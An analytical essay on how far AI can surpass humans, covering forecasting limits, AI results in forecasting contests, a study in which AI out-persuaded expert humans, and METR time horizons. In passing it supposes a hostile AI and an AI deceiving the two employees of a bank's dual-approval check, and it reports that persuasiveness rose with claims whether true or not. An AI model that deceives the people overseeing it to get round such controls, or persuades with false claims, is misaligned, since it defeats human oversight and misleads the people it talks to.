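However capable an AI becomes, a person using it can match it by always accepting its answers. But the pair may do worse than the AI alone if the person overrules it at the wrong times. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the person overrules it in 20 of the 100. If the AI would have been right in 16 of those 20 and the person is right in only 12, the pair gets 86 right, four fewer than the AI alone.

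The formula also assumes that the AI is working for the person. If people face a hostile system b, the relevant comparison is between S(b, f) and S(h + a, f), where a is whatever AI they can still trust. System b may be much more capable than a. Economic competition is a separate problem, because an employer who finds that h + a does no better than a has little reason to keep paying h.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on their website AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems themselves, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A bank's rule that two employees must approve every large payment is one such limit. It might still fail if an AI could deceive both employees, so its strength depends partly on how much better AI can become at persuasion.

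### How chance limits a forecaster

Grace's examples of tasks with little headroom include solving a Rubik's cube reliably, improving a fork that is already 95% as good as a fork can be, and predicting the weather far ahead, because weather is chaotic. She expects more headroom where thinking speed is the bottleneck or where people use inefficient methods, as they do in mental arithmetic. In competitive tasks, even a small lead may be enough to win. She guesses there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but she doesn't think this is obvious.

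Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to "blow past human performance", as it does in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they say, events are partly random, so some error is unavoidable, and people are already close to the minimum. They give two examples in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) quotes in full. They predict that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

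Chance limits someone forecasting elections just as it limits someone predicting a biased coin. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows this and says 80% has an expected score of

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16,

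and nobody can expect to do better. More generally, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is irreducible chance, and the second is how much the forecaster could improve. A trained human who says 70% has an expected score of 0.17, which a perfect forecaster would improve on by only 0.01. Someone who says 50% has an expected score of 0.25 and could improve by 0.09, nine times as much.

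A small improvement can still be valuable. If a bet costs 70p and pays £1 when the event happens, someone who knows the true chance is 80% can expect a profit of 10p, or 14% of the stake. A machine that found hundreds of such bets could make a lot of money, until rival machines pushed up the price.

This limit is different from the no-free-lunch theorem, in which all methods tie when averaged across all possible problems. The questions here come from the real world, and someone who understands them better scores higher, up to a maximum. The limit also applies to one task at a time, so we can't infer from the randomness of elections how much better a machine could be at hacking or designing computer chips.

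Chance and ignorance can also be hard to distinguish. A forecaster with better information might divide events that all seemed 80% likely into some that are nearly certain and some that are unlikely. Each group would then have its own, lower minimum error. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need to show that no forecaster could reduce the remaining uncertainty, not just that the best people so far have failed to.

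### How much room forecasting has

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks there may be little room for better forecasting. The markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, which makes their games unusually hard to predict. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than always guessing 50% would have earned. On Metaculus, a forecasting website with mostly geopolitical questions, the professionals' score is 0.13 better than that baseline. World politics therefore seems more predictable than sport, although the comparison doesn't show how much forecasters could still improve.

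The same essay roughly estimates the maximum score AI could reach, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team scores 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. If AI improves on the best people by about as much as markets improved on simple models, its maximum will be 56. An analogy with the best team's lead over ordinary professionals gives 65. The third estimate, 85, comes from chess, where computers can now beat top players even after giving up material worth more than two pawns.

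These numbers rest on crude conversions between very different activities, as Astral Codex Ten admits, but they show that a large lead on a scale can mean a modest change in a forecast. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, forecasters with scores of 56, 65 and 85 would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. Whether that counts as "meaningfully" outperforming humans depends on what people use the forecasts for.

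### AI in forecasting contests

In each season's Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Luck matters a lot with so few questions. By July, Preseen's AI was about 40th in the summer contest, while two humans and two other AI systems from the spring top ten were doing well again.

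Metaculus also compares AI models with professional forecasters on a common scale. From those results, Astral Codex Ten estimated in July that the best AI systems scored about 31 and top professionals about 36. The AI score includes an allowance for *scaffolding*, software that guides a model through a long research process, which Metaculus had found to be worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. AI was improving by 0.9 points a month, so it would catch up with the top professionals within six months if the trend continued.

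Other results are more impressive, but they are narrower or less reliable. Preseen's AI beat every human in a Metaculus contest limited to finance. The founder of one AI forecasting company said its system had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting site in seven months, but couldn't do it again because the easy money had gone. A forum review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, warns that most claims that AI matches the best humans come from backtesting, in which an AI "predicts" events whose outcomes are already known. Nobody has reliably reproduced those results on large numbers of live questions.

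So by July the forecasting prediction had not failed, because AI had no clear lead over trained individuals in geopolitics, let alone over teams with tools. The Cup's rankings also don't show how much human entrants relied on AI. But the prediction, as Astral Codex Ten quotes it, has no deadline, and the trend is against it. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to the essay, argues that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion will probably fail, but that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about how slowly the labour market will change.

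### Against champions and canvassers

The evidence of an AI lead is much stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat in which a human or an AI tried to persuade them. They did not know which it was. The table shows how many more points the AI moved people than each group of humans did.

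| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion contest | 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week to prepare | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

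The last two rows come from slightly different statistical models. In the model used for the coached debaters, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching may have helped a little, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

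The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims, whether or not they were true.

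The people in these contests worked alone and had no AI help during their conversations. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the debaters used their coaching tool only beforehand. A canvasser who could paste in an AI's messages might match its results, but the AI would then do most of the persuading.

Supporting a policy also isn't the same as acting against one's own interests. Donating part of a £1 bonus does cost the donor something, but many people are glad to help a children's charity. Persuading someone to hand over their savings to a swindler would be a much closer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The experiments therefore don't refute it. They do undermine the reason behind it, because if trained humans were already close to the limit of persuasion, general-purpose AI models with a suitable prompt could not have beaten them by this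 much. They also show that AI can surpass experts at a task much less clearly defined than Go.

It is less clear how much power this ability would bring. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either. Participants had also agreed to spend several minutes chatting with a stranger. People might persuade better face to face, or when talking to friends who trust them.

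### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The horizon compares the model with a skilled individual, but it doesn't measure how far ahead or behind the model is. Suppose a model with a two-hour horizon needs five minutes for each attempt at a two-hour task. If its attempts are independent, it needs two on average to succeed, which takes ten minutes. That is twelve times as fast as the person, if someone can recognise a correct answer immediately. If checking each attempt takes an hour, the total rises to 130 minutes, and the person would finish sooner.

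A time horizon also doesn't measure what the same person could do with the model's help. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, warns of a big gap between models and products, and says evaluating a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. Sixteen hours is only two working days for one person, a very small part of an effort like the Manhattan Project.
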